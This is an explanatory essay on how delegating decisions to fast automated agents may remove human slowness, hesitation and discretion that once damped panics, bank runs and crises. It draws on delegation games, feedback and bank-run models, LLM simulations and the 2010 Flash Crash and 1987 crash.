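# Loss of human friction when decisions are delegated to fast automated agents

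## The argument and the terms it uses

Human friction is the slowness, hesitation and discretion of people who carry out decisions. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have made parts of the argument that this friction has kept some market panics, bank runs and military crises from spreading, and that fast software agents which do exactly as instructed will remove it, even if every agent serves its owner well. Unlike more familiar worries about AI systems that malfunction or are used by criminals, this argument applies even if the systems work and their owners mean no harm.

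*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an automated assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. The user gains flexibility and loses nothing. But if most diners have such an assistant, every restaurant is fully booked by mid-morning, people can't get the tables they want, and kitchens prepare for guests who cancel that evening. Nearly everyone is worse off than when each person booked one table.

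Hammond and colleagues call the case low-stakes and attribute the earlier absence of such problems to "technical, legal, or social barriers", without saying which barrier protected restaurants. It was most likely the bother of telephoning. In a town with thirty restaurants, booking them all and keeping one table would have taken thirty calls to book and twenty-nine to cancel, many of them embarrassing. Nobody had created that bother to protect anyone. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise a similar possibility for markets that match people with one another. They ask whether agents that search easily on everyone's behalf might cause enough congestion to cancel the gains from easier search, and they leave the question open.

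### Principals, agents and friction

A principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf somebody makes a decision. An agent is whoever or whatever acts for the principal, such as a broker, a lieutenant or, in most current discussions, a software system that can act without asking at each step. A principal delegates by handing a task to an agent. A faithful agent carries out its principal's instructions fully and without reluctance.

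A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for all or most parties than another they could have reached by acting together. The term covers two situations that Hammond and colleagues distinguish. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. In conflict, agents have different goals and miss an outcome that would have left some of them better off and none worse off. The overbooked restaurants count as a conflict in this broad sense, since the diners compete for the same tables.

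Human friction has three parts, and an everyday case shows each.

- Slowness is the time that passes between a signal and a person's action on it, whether or not the person has any doubts. Someone reads an insulting email on a train, cannot answer before the evening, and by then writes a milder reply.
- Hesitation is holding back from an action because one doubts the signal or fears the consequences. A neighbour hears a smoke alarm through the wall and waits a minute before calling the fire brigade, because it is probably burnt toast.
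- Discretion is departing from an instruction by refusing it, delaying it or applying it leniently. A traffic warden sees the driver running back to the car and puts the ticket book away.

A secretary told to book every table in town would supply all three kinds of friction. The calls would take an afternoon, and the secretary would worry about what the restaurants might think and might well book two tables and report that the rest were full. Friction also has costs to weigh against its benefits. For example, the neighbour's minute of delay matters a great deal if the house is on fire.

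### Control and cooperation

An agent that does just what its principal wants can still cause trouble of this kind. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows why. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, only the agents act, and the results affect the principals. A failure of control occurs when an agent does not follow its principal's preferences, either because it pursues something else or because it is not competent enough. A failure of cooperation occurs when the agents do not reach a good result together, which can happen even if each acts exactly as its principal would wish.

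Their example has two self-driving cars that must each choose between a motorway and a road along the beach. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but congestion takes 3 points off each score if both choose the motorway and 2 points if both choose the beach road. If a car takes the motorway when its passenger would rather see the sea, that is a failure of control. If instead each car's scores match its passenger's wishes perfectly, the motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does. It brings 6 points instead of 0 if the other car is on the beach road, and 3 instead of 2 if the other car is on the motorway. Both cars therefore take the motorway. Neither has disobeyed anyone or made a mistake, but each passenger gets 3, when taking turns on the motorway would have given them an average of 4.

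The loss can be far greater than one point. Sourbut and colleagues prove that some games with only two players and two choices each have perfect control and a single stable outcome, yet that outcome falls short of the best attainable one by nearly the whole distance between the ideal result and the worst. The proof does not show how often real situations resemble these games.

An experiment by Hammond and colleagues produced the same pattern with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Following a local rule more closely made each model better at driving in the country whose rules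 it had learned but made the pair worse at clearing a path. The researchers built the clash of rules into the experiment, so the figures don't estimate the danger on real roads.

In the terms of delegation games, human friction is often a failure of control, as when the secretary books two tables instead of thirty. The argument about friction holds only if such lapses sometimes leave the group better off than perfect obedience would. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this. Sourbut and colleagues show that allowing agents to fall short of their best response never improves the worst possible result, and that in some games tiny lapses can take everyone from the ideal result to almost the worst one. In the example of the two cars, the passengers' combined score rises from 6 to 8 if one car takes the beach road by mistake, but falls to 0 if both do. Friction helps only where people's lapses tend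 towards restraint and more restraint would improve the result, so only evidence can show whether it has helped in markets and wars.

### The four premises

The full argument has four premises:

1. Some situations go wrong when everyone acts at once on their own best response.
2. Human friction has prevented or weakened some of these failures.
3. Delegation to fast, faithful agents removes that friction.
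4. Nothing else will replace it unless somebody designs the replacement.

If all four premises hold, a world of perfectly obedient agents could suffer more crashes, runs and wars than a world of people who are slow and sometimes disobey. Several works make parts of this argument, but none discussed here states all four premises.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give a general account of the first. They argue that the usual division of AI dangers into misuse and accidents considers only the last link in the chain, the person who abused the system or the system that misbehaved. They add a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the pressures on everyone who has to make decisions around it. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation,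 and on one prominent interpretation this helped to start and widen a war that, many argue, grew largely out of defensive decisions. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but on that interpretation the trains did harm even though they ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. In the terms used here, the steepness depends on feedback strength, which is how large a reaction each round of action provokes in the next, and on similarity, which is how far the participants respond to the same signal in the same way.

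Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, explain why delegation to AI is likely to involve many parties. They classify delegation by whether it involves one or many human stakeholders and one or many AI systems. Most technical work on AI safety, they write, has concentrated on one stakeholder and one system. Their "multiplicity thesis" is that this arrangement will not last. Soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in its control, its makers may disagree over what to do with it, and both its makers and rival researchers will have reasons to copy it. Critch and Krueger were concerned with human extinction, but the reasoning applies equally to assistants that book restaurant tables. A safeguard that works for one person with one agent may not work when a million people each have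 one.

The security analyst Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, has come closest to the premises about friction itself. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he describes a person who must approve each attack as a "natural fail-safe". If the weapon begins to choose the wrong targets, the person can stop it before it does more damage, whereas an autonomous weapon might continue until it runs out of ammunition. The harm depends on how dangerous the task is and how much time passes before the failure is corrected. This part of his case concerns failures of control, since he defines a failure as behaviour the operator did not intend.

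Scharre's broader idea of a "flash war" is named after the flash crash, a fall in prices within minutes that automated trading can produce. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he points out that stock markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, and that battlefields have no equivalent. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he describes opposing systems interacting so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. Even if no weapon malfunctioned and each side's system responded to the other's moves just as its commanders had specified, the exchange could still grow into a war that neither side wanted.

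### Where the premises are open to dispute

Delegating decisions to fast software does not necessarily remove friction, because the software can still stop to ask, or refuse. Scharre's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised this objection after Scharre cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 reported an apparent American missile attack as a false alarm. Scharre said that an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. Rodriguez replied that language models, unlike older automation, can weigh context and stakes, and that developers can train them to be cautious. Scharre allowed that AI systems may one day understand ambiguous orders of the kind officers receive, such as permission to use force in self-defence coupled with a warning not to start a war, but he preferred not to rely on it.

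The assumption that automated agents carry out instructions faithfully is also an idealisation. Hadfield and Koh compare instructions to an AI agent with contracts, which can never cover every case, and conclude that nobody can be sure what such an agent is optimising. They also note that developers can, in principle, build agents with no inclination to shirk. Shirking is one way human agents soften what principals ask of them, so how much discretion remains after delegation will depend on what developers put in its place.

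Automation can also give people more time. Scharre accepts that faster and more reliable detection of missile launches could leave leaders more of the few minutes they have to decide. Gathering information faster and acting on it faster have opposite effects on a crisis, so the premise holds most clearly where software does the acting.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that owners will choose to keep hesitation in their agents. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report a civilian case from early 2018, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian it had detected in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking system, a built-in form of hesitation, for fear that an over-sensitive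 brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

That case also bears on the final premise, because it suggests that a designed replacement needs some protection from people who find it inconvenient. A replacement can be simple. A restaurant can charge a deposit for each booking, which makes thirty reservations expensive however quickly an assistant can place them, but someone still has to introduce the charge. Hadfield and Koh make this point about markets in general, arguing that the legal and private institutions trade depends on arose among humans for human use, and that agents will need new ones.

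Critch and Krueger describe a more optimistic view, that people could coordinate their use of powerful AI by ordinary political means. Its supporters can point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which was agreed in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. Diplomacy at that pace can set a rule in advance, but it cannot interrupt a reaction among automated agents that is over in minutes.

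## How slowness, hesitation and discretion act on a feedback loop

A feedback loop exists when the results of people's actions affect what they do next. In a panic, a trader sells, the price falls, and the lower price alarms other traders, who sell as well. Human slowness limits how many rounds of reaction fit into an hour, while human hesitation and discretion make each round smaller. Two small models show why this difference matters. Both are invented illustrations, with round numbers that do not describe any actual market or bank.

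### Rounds of reaction

Suppose each round of a reaction is g times as large as the round before it, where g is the feedback strength. If g is 1.1, a hundred sales in one round lead to 110 in the next and 121 in the round after that. If g is 0.9, they lead to 90 and then 81. People who need ten minutes to notice a fall and act on it get through six rounds in an hour, while software that needs one minute gets through sixty. The table gives the size of a round after one hour as a multiple of its size at the start.

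| Feedback strength (g) | Six rounds an hour | Sixty rounds an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.77 | 304 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.002 |

Speed makes an unstable feedback loop much worse, but it helps a stable one settle sooner. At a feedback strength of 0.9, the software has almost stopped selling within an hour, while each round of selling by the people is still about half as large as the first.

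Slowness alone does not stop an unstable reaction. The people take ten hours to complete sixty rounds, nine hours longer than the agents, but their reaction also grows to 304 times its original size. The extra time helps only if something happens during it, such as the exchange closing for the night or somebody establishing that the rumour was false. Often the reaction will need a stabiliser, a person or institution that can stop it, such as a central bank, an exchange or a head of state.

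Hesitation and discretion can do more than slowness because they can lower the feedback strength, which is the size of each round of selling relative to the last. If one in ten of the people who would have sold decides to wait and see, a feedback strength of 1.1 falls to 0.99, and each round is smaller than the last, however many there are. The same happens if every broker sells only nine-tenths of what the client asked for. In this model, fast agents that sometimes hold back are safer than slow agents that never do. But a little restraint is enough only when the feedback strength is barely above 1. If each round were twice the size of the last, more than half of the participants would have to hold back.

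In a real panic, the strength of the feedback changes over time, if only because people eventually have nothing left to sell. Slowness can also weaken the feedback, since people with more time may learn something that changes their minds, or may simply calm down.

Testing the mechanism on an actual panic requires knowing how strongly each round provoked the next, how long a round took, and how long the stabiliser needed to act. Slowness was not what contained the panic if the reaction was shrinking anyway, or if nobody used the extra time.

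### Feedback strength in share markets

Researchers have tried to measure feedback strength in markets with the Hawkes process, a statistical model originally used to describe earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, each event makes further events more likely for a while. The branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event sets off, corresponds to g. According to *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014), a chain of events dies out if the ratio is below 1, and the ratio also equals the share of events that come from within the market. At a ratio of 0.9, nine in ten price changes are reactions to earlier ones.

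Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied the model to the E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract whose price follows an index of large American companies. Using windows of 10 to 30 minutes, they found that the branching ratio rose between 1998 and 2010, and they attributed the rise to automated trading. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found that the ratio stayed close to 1, while the shortest delay at which one price change triggered another fell exponentially, roughly in step with the growing speed of computers.

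Hardiman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short windows. Some market reactions take hours or days, so a 30-minute window misses them. As traders became faster, more of their reactions fell inside the window, so feedback appeared to grow even if its total stayed the same. To check this, they generated artificial data with a branching ratio of exactly 1 and progressively shorter delays, and analysed it with short windows as Filimonov and Sornette had done. The estimated ratio rose year after year.

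*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) showed that data with no feedback can produce a measured ratio near 1 if the general level of activity shifts during the period. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review, still described both the best method and the true behaviour of the ratio as matters of debate.

If Hardiman and colleagues are right, automation changed how quickly traders react to one another but not how strongly. That would fit the account of slowness given above. It would be harder to reconcile with the idea that hesitation once held markets well below the danger point, because feedback strength was already close to 1 in 1998. These estimates are averages over two months, though, and a panic lasting an hour may behave quite differently.

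### A run against a rescue

The example of a bank illustrates the value of the time gained by slowness. Suppose a bank holds deposits of 100, keeps 20 in cash and has lent out the rest. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) describes the mismatch between a bank's loans, which it can't sell quickly at a good price, and its deposits, which customers can withdraw whenever they like. A rescue, such as an emergency loan from the central bank, takes T hours to arrange.

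If depositors withdraw 0.5 an hour and the rescue takes 36 hours, the bank loses 18 and survives. If they withdraw 20 an hour, the cash is gone after one hour, and the rescue comes 35 hours too late. Withdrawals are now forty times as fast, and the bank again loses only 18 if the rescue also becomes forty times as fast, arriving in 54 minutes (T = 0.9). The danger depends on the speed of the reaction relative to the speed of the stabiliser, so if agents made both faster by the same factor, the bank would be no worse off.

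Hesitation can also close the gap, but in this example it would have to be nearly universal. For the cash to last 36 hours, withdrawals must stay below about 0.56 an hour, so hesitation would have to prevent more than 97% of the withdrawals in the faster run. Depositors sometimes withdraw far faster than 0.5 an hour, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why people would join a run on a bank that could pay everybody if they left it alone. Its model works for any suitable numbers, and the ones here are made up. A hundred people deposit 1 each. The bank's investments double the money by the end of the period, but return only the original sum if the bank ends them early. Twenty depositors will need their money early, and neither they nor the bank know in advance who they are. The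 bank therefore promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever is left at the end.

If only the twenty withdraw, the bank pays out 25. The remaining 75 grows to 150, and each of the eighty who waited gets 1.875. Anyone who can wait does better by waiting. But if all hundred try to withdraw, the bank pays the first eighty in the queue and has nothing for the last twenty. Anyone who expects a run does best to join it, early if possible. With these numbers, the tipping point is sixty withdrawals, where waiting and withdrawing both pay 1.25. Beyond that, waiting pays less.

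Almost anything can start a bank run, as long as everybody sees it. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a gloomy government forecast and even sunspots. The signal need not be related to the bank's health, because each depositor's decision depends on what the others will do.

The model puts all early withdrawals in a single period, so a run is possible at any speed, and slowness matters only because the queue may still be short when help arrives. Hesitation has a more direct effect. In the example, forty of the eighty people who don't need their money must panic before panicking becomes the right decision. If more than forty of them doubt the rumour, or can't be bothered to go to the bank, the run fails and those who left their money in end up with more than those who withdrew it. A faithful agent that expects a run would withdraw without hesitating, and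 its owner would have no grounds for complaint.

Diamond and Dybvig also show that a bank can remove the reason for running by announcing that it will stop paying out after fifty withdrawals. Everyone who waits is then sure of at least 1.5, so nobody joins a run and the bank never has to carry out the threat. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need their money. Otherwise some of them may be unable to withdraw it. Deposit insurance, which the government can back with taxes, avoids that problem. Emergency lending by a central bank can also prevent runs. Like any stabiliser, it has to be fast and depositors have to believe in it, because doubts about whether the central bank will lend can themselves set off a run. Diamond and Dybvig point to the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve allowed little such lending.

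Simulations with language models give some support to both points. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Ruaño and Rajan, 2026), language models played the depositors in simulated bank runs. Among uninsured depositors, 81.3% withdrew, compared with 34.5% of insured ones. Insurance weakened the run without slowing any depositor down, though the share of insured depositors who withdrew was still large.

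In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested eight copies of a language model that had lent money to one borrower, whose debts fell due before its investments paid out. As each debt fell due, the lender could renew the loan or demand repayment. The borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 runs, and in 26 of these it did so before its first investments had paid out. As in the example of the bank, the money was on its way but came too late. Early restraint went with better outcomes. When participants could bind themselves to leave their money in place, games in which more than 45% of the funds were bound within three rounds ended well 82% of the time, against 37% where the share was 10% or less. This is a correlation, and the groups that committed early may have been calmer to begin with.

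### Systems that leave no time to recover

After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general account of systems in which nobody has time to step in. He called them tightly coupled. According to his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, their processes cannot wait, the steps must come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, reorder it or find a substitute. A university is loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher and postpone or withdraw a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, because nobody can contain the failure once it breaks.

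In Perrow's comparison, tightly coupled systems have only the safety margins that designers deliberately put there, while in loosely coupled systems some margins are "fortuitously available". The bother of telephoning thirty restaurants, a form of human friction, is a fortuitous margin. If fast agents tighten a system's coupling, it loses its accidental margins and is left with only the designed ones.

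At Three Mile Island the operators followed their training, which made matters worse because their instruments were giving them correct but misleading information. Over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow credits the insight of a person who arrived fresh, some two hours into the accident, with saving the rest. If the accident had run its course in ten minutes, that person would have arrived too late to help.

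Tight coupling also makes a stabiliser hard to design. Perrow argues that fast processes need central decisions because only the people at the top can see the whole system. But in a complex system, failures interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and often only the people on the spot can make sense of them. He saw no clear way to meet both needs without redesigning the system.

Perrow himself set limits on his theory. Tight coupling spreads failures but need not cause them. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) wrote that tight coupling let failures cascade in the 2008 financial crisis, but that the causes were deregulation, fraud and years of ignored warnings. He was also surprised that when many computers failed to handle the year 2000 date change, the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. People had spent years preparing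 and were watching closely that night, so the episode is weak evidence about systems that nobody is watching. Still, it is a reason not to assume that many fast agents will automatically form one connected system.

### Speed and similarity

Speed and similarity are separate properties of automated agents, though warnings often treat them as one. Hammond and colleagues list them under different headings in their account of the risks, with feedback loops under destabilising dynamics and homogeneity under network effects.

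The speed at which agents decide does not determine whether they act alike. If all the residents of a town leave for the seaside on the first Saturday of August, they will cause a traffic jam even if they decided to go in January. If half of the trading programs in a market sell when a price falls and the other half buy, their reactions largely cancel out, however fast they trade.

Similarity can do harm without any feedback. In the bank example, suppose the owners of a fifth of the deposits use the same assistant, and it withdraws their money when it reads a certain headline. The bank runs out of cash in the first round. Slowing depositors' reactions to one another would not help, because no depositor reacted to another. A greater variety of assistants or a larger cash reserve would help. Similarity can also raise the feedback strength, since a falling price provokes more sales if everyone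 treats it as a reason to sell.

In a bank-run experiment by Fu and colleagues, fifteen depositors, all copies of the same language model, decided over twelve rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. They ran the experiment five times with each of seven models. The bank failed every time with four of the models, survived once with a fifth and twice with a sixth, and survived all five times with the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Every group acted at the same pace and consisted of identical copies, so the difference must come from what each model was inclined to do, not from speed or similarity. Copying then spread that inclination to the whole group, whether it helped or harmed the bank.

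The inclination didn't carry over from one situation to another. The DeepSeek model, which never lost the bank, lost the borrower in all five of its debt games. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet lost every bank but saved the borrower three times out of five. A regulator who had tested only one situation would have drawn the wrong conclusion about either model. The researchers set the conditions near the point where a run could go either way, so the overall failure rate of 77% is weak evidence about real banks. They also never mixed different models in one group, which would have tested similarity directly.

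Copies of one model don't always act alike. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes language models that place different orders from one run to the next, even when demand and stock are identical. This variation may keep agents from all making the same move at once, but in a supply chain it also adds a disturbance.

### When delay does the harm

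In a panic, each action pushes the situation further from where it was. In many other loops, people act to bring something back to where it should be, as a driver steers back to the middle of the lane. In these loops, a late reaction can cause swings that a prompt one would avoid.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, illustrates the effect of delay with a hammer and a restaurant. When driving in a nail, the rule "hit it again if it still sticks out" works because each blow takes effect at once. A diner who followed the same rule would order dinner from every passing waiter while still hungry, and several more dinners would be on their way by the time the first plate arrived.

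The same thing happens to a shopkeeper who is ten crates short and whose deliveries take four weeks. If she orders ten crates every week until the shelf is full, she will have ordered forty before the first ten arrive, and thirty of them are surplus. If she orders only a quarter of the missing amount each week, her surplus never reaches four crates. She does best if she counts the crates already on their way and orders ten once. Slowness does harm here, and a half-hearted response reduces it. So the parts of human friction can work against each other, and anyone who praises friction in general has to say which part they mean.

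Sterman tested people's behaviour with the beer game, a board-game version of a supply chain used in business schools. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next, and each tries to keep costs down. In a common version, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight from a certain week onwards. This one increase is enough to cause large swings in orders all the way up the chain. Sterman found that players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Most of them blamed the swings on events outside the chain, although their own orders had caused them.

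Researchers call this growth of swings the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as stock managers, measures it by comparing how much demand varies at neighbouring stages of the chain. A ratio above 1 means that the swings grow from stage to stage. Shorter delays and better information would each reduce the overshoot. In a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue, which *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats with language models, the swings became smaller but did not disappear when players could see one another's stocks.

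Stabilisers work through correcting loops, as the shopkeeper does in the beer game. A central bank that takes a day to notice a run and another day to lend faces similar delays, and faster software would help it, provided that the software kept track of lending already on its way. An institution that slowed every agent in a financial system, including its own, might gain nothing. In the bank example, if withdrawals run at half the speed but the rescue takes twice as long, depositors withdraw the same total before the rescue is complete.

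Hesitation can also do harm when a good result depends on people acting together. In another of the games by Fu and colleagues, fifteen investors could each pledge one unit to a project that needed fourteen. Money in the pool earned nothing before the project started, so each investor had a reason to let the others go first. The project failed to start in 8 of 35 runs, including all five played by Claude Sonnet. Nobody panicked or lost a deposit in those runs, but the investors were too cautious to start a project that would have paid all of them.

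## Slowness in securities markets: crashes and automated trading

Share and futures markets automated decisions earlier than banks or armies did, so they offer the longest record for testing two of the premises: that human friction has prevented failures, and that delegation to fast, faithful agents removes it. Prices crashed in October 1987, when people still took many orders by telephone or traded face to face, and again in May 2010, when software could trade more than a thousand contracts in a second.

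### The sale on 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The commissions expressed no view on the report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of its summary.

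Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, the share-index future that Hardiman and colleagues studied, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, and had no instructions about price or how long the sale should take.

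Events then moved quickly:

- Until 2:41, fast traders and other buyers absorbed the sales. The fast traders built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts.
- From 2:41 to 2:44, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding. The price fell 3% in four minutes.
- From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, short of other buyers, the fast traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 and added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.
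- At 2:45:28, with less than 1% of the morning's buy orders left, the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
- At 2:45:33 trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund company's program went on selling until about 2:51.

The selling program had its own feedback loop. Suppose each contract it sold led to eleven contracts of trading in the next minute, as fast traders bought and resold it. Since the program sold nine per cent of the previous minute's volume, it would then have sold about one more contract. If each sale had led to more trading than that, the program's own sales would have made it sell faster. The regulators' staff found that it placed orders faster as trading volume rose, even though the market had probably not yet absorbed the earlier ones. In the last seconds before the pause, the fast traders were trading about 135 contracts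 for each one they kept, so volume was a poor guide to how much anyone wanted to buy.

The fund company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. People entered some of those orders by hand, programs that took account of price and time handled the others, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. In May 2010 the whole sale took about twenty minutes. This is the most direct comparison available between a slower sale that involved human judgement and a fast one that did not, but it covers only two days, and the market was in much worse shape on the second.

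The program also may not have served its owner well. It followed its instructions exactly, but the owner can hardly have wanted to sell billions of dollars' worth of contracts without regard to price. By Sourbut and colleagues' definitions, that was at least partly a failure of control. A broker with the same order would probably have called the client when the price began to drop.

### What the fast traders did

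*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the fast traders. The four economists had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and they had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the buyer's and seller's accounts. The regulators' narrative drew partly on an early version of this study, so the two are not independent.

The study sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. Some accounts bought and sold all day and never held much, which made them middlemen between sellers and buyers. The study classed the 16 busiest of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the sale was for 75,000. They could hold contracts briefly until longer-term buyers arrived, but had far too little capacity to take the place of those buyers.

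On the three previous days, high-frequency traders' holdings had moved with prices in a regular way, and the study found no significant change in that pattern as prices fell. The market makers' pattern did change. In the last moments before the pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts and prices dropped further, while market makers kept what they had bought until after trading resumed. The slower traders therefore showed some restraint that the faster ones did not, but they never held more than about 1,500 contracts, too few for their restraint to have made much difference.

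Fast traders also gained at the expense of slower ones. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the days before the crash, high-frequency traders normally did 34% of the buying at the lowest asking price. Their share was 58% in the last hundred contracts traded before that price rose, and 15% just after. Before the rises, they were buying from traders who had not yet updated their prices. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by insisting on trading immediately, ahead of everyone else.

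### Five seconds without trading

The exchange's software paused trading automatically when the waiting orders would have moved the price too far. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held the same kind of auction that opens each trading day, setting a single starting price from all the orders collected.

The regulators' staff observed that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause. They concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and let programs reset. The fund company's trades support this conclusion. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 or so in the six minutes after it, when prices were rising. A sale of that size and speed was therefore not enough to make prices fall once buyers had returned.

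However, the pause is weak evidence for the value of human slowness. Five seconds is barely long enough for a person to read a screen and make a decision, so much of the response must have come from software. If the exchange had kept trading while people decided at their usual speed, the price might have kept falling. Unlike ordinary human slowness, the pause stopped everyone at once, including sellers.

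Besides delaying trading, the exchange collected all the orders and matched them together in an auction, whereas in ordinary trading each sale had been matched with the few buyers left at that instant. The auction may have done more good than the delay. Bargain hunters might also have reversed the fall without any pause, since the price had dropped by more than 5% in under five minutes. Trading stopped only once that day, so nobody can separate these explanations.

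The fall in individual shares shows how hesitation can make a crash worse. The sudden drop in the E-mini triggered pauses that many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had built into their systems. People then had to decide whether to restart. They wondered whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market. Others traded by hand but could keep up with only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

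These people were careful and had sensible doubts, but their absence left almost no buyers. Small investors' orders to sell if a price dropped went through automatically at whatever price was available. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Over 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10% of their earlier price, so the damage was concentrated where buyers had withdrawn.

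Hesitation thus weakens the feedback only when sellers hesitate. If buyers hesitate, each sale pushes the price down further and the feedback grows stronger. The general argument about friction is usually about reluctant sellers, but stopping a crash also requires buyers willing to act promptly while others are afraid.

### October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss. People did the trading, but much of their selling followed a formula. Large investors tried to limit their losses through portfolio insurance, a method that required them to sell share-index futures as prices fell and to sell more if prices fell further. Citing the presidential task force that investigated the crash, among other sources, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) puts the shares under such formulas at $60–90 billion and notes that a handful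 of institutions did a large part of the selling.

Slowness did not prevent the crash and may have made it sharper. Prices had already been falling in the previous week. According to the task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady, the formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales by the Friday evening, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. That left about $8 billion of sales for Monday, and traders who knew how the formulas worked had a strong reason to sell first. Many people seem to have used the weekend to decide to sell. The night after the crash was more useful because it gave the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, time to act. Before trading opened on Tuesday, it announced that it was ready to supply the financial system with money, and prices steadied later that day.

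Human dealers did not reliably slow the selling either. On the New York Stock Exchange, each share had a specialist with a duty to keep trading orderly. Many specialists bought heavily on the Monday, but some ran short of money and others ended up selling. On the Nasdaq market, investors reached dealers by telephone, and many complained that nobody answered. Some dealers may have been avoiding the calls, while others had more than they could answer. Nasdaq responded by requiring dealers to take part in a system that filled small orders automatically, which removed some of their discretion.

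The 1987 crash is hard to reconcile with the view that human friction used to keep markets safe. The fall was about four times as large as the sudden drop of 2010. Prices in 2010 were close to their earlier level by about 3:00 the same afternoon, but the Dow took nearly two years to return to its August 1987 peak. The two crashes had different causes, and investors in 1987 may have had better reasons to think shares were overpriced. Still, a market full of people crashed, and like the program of 2010, those people were following a rule that required selling regardless of price.

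### Forced selling in October 2025

Many customers of cryptocurrency exchanges trade with borrowed money and leave a deposit as security. If losses reduce the deposit below a set level, the exchange's software closes the position at once, at any hour, without asking the customer. Each forced sale can lower the price and push another customer's deposit below the limit. A stockbroker in the same situation has traditionally telephoned the client to ask for more money, and often allowed some time to find it.

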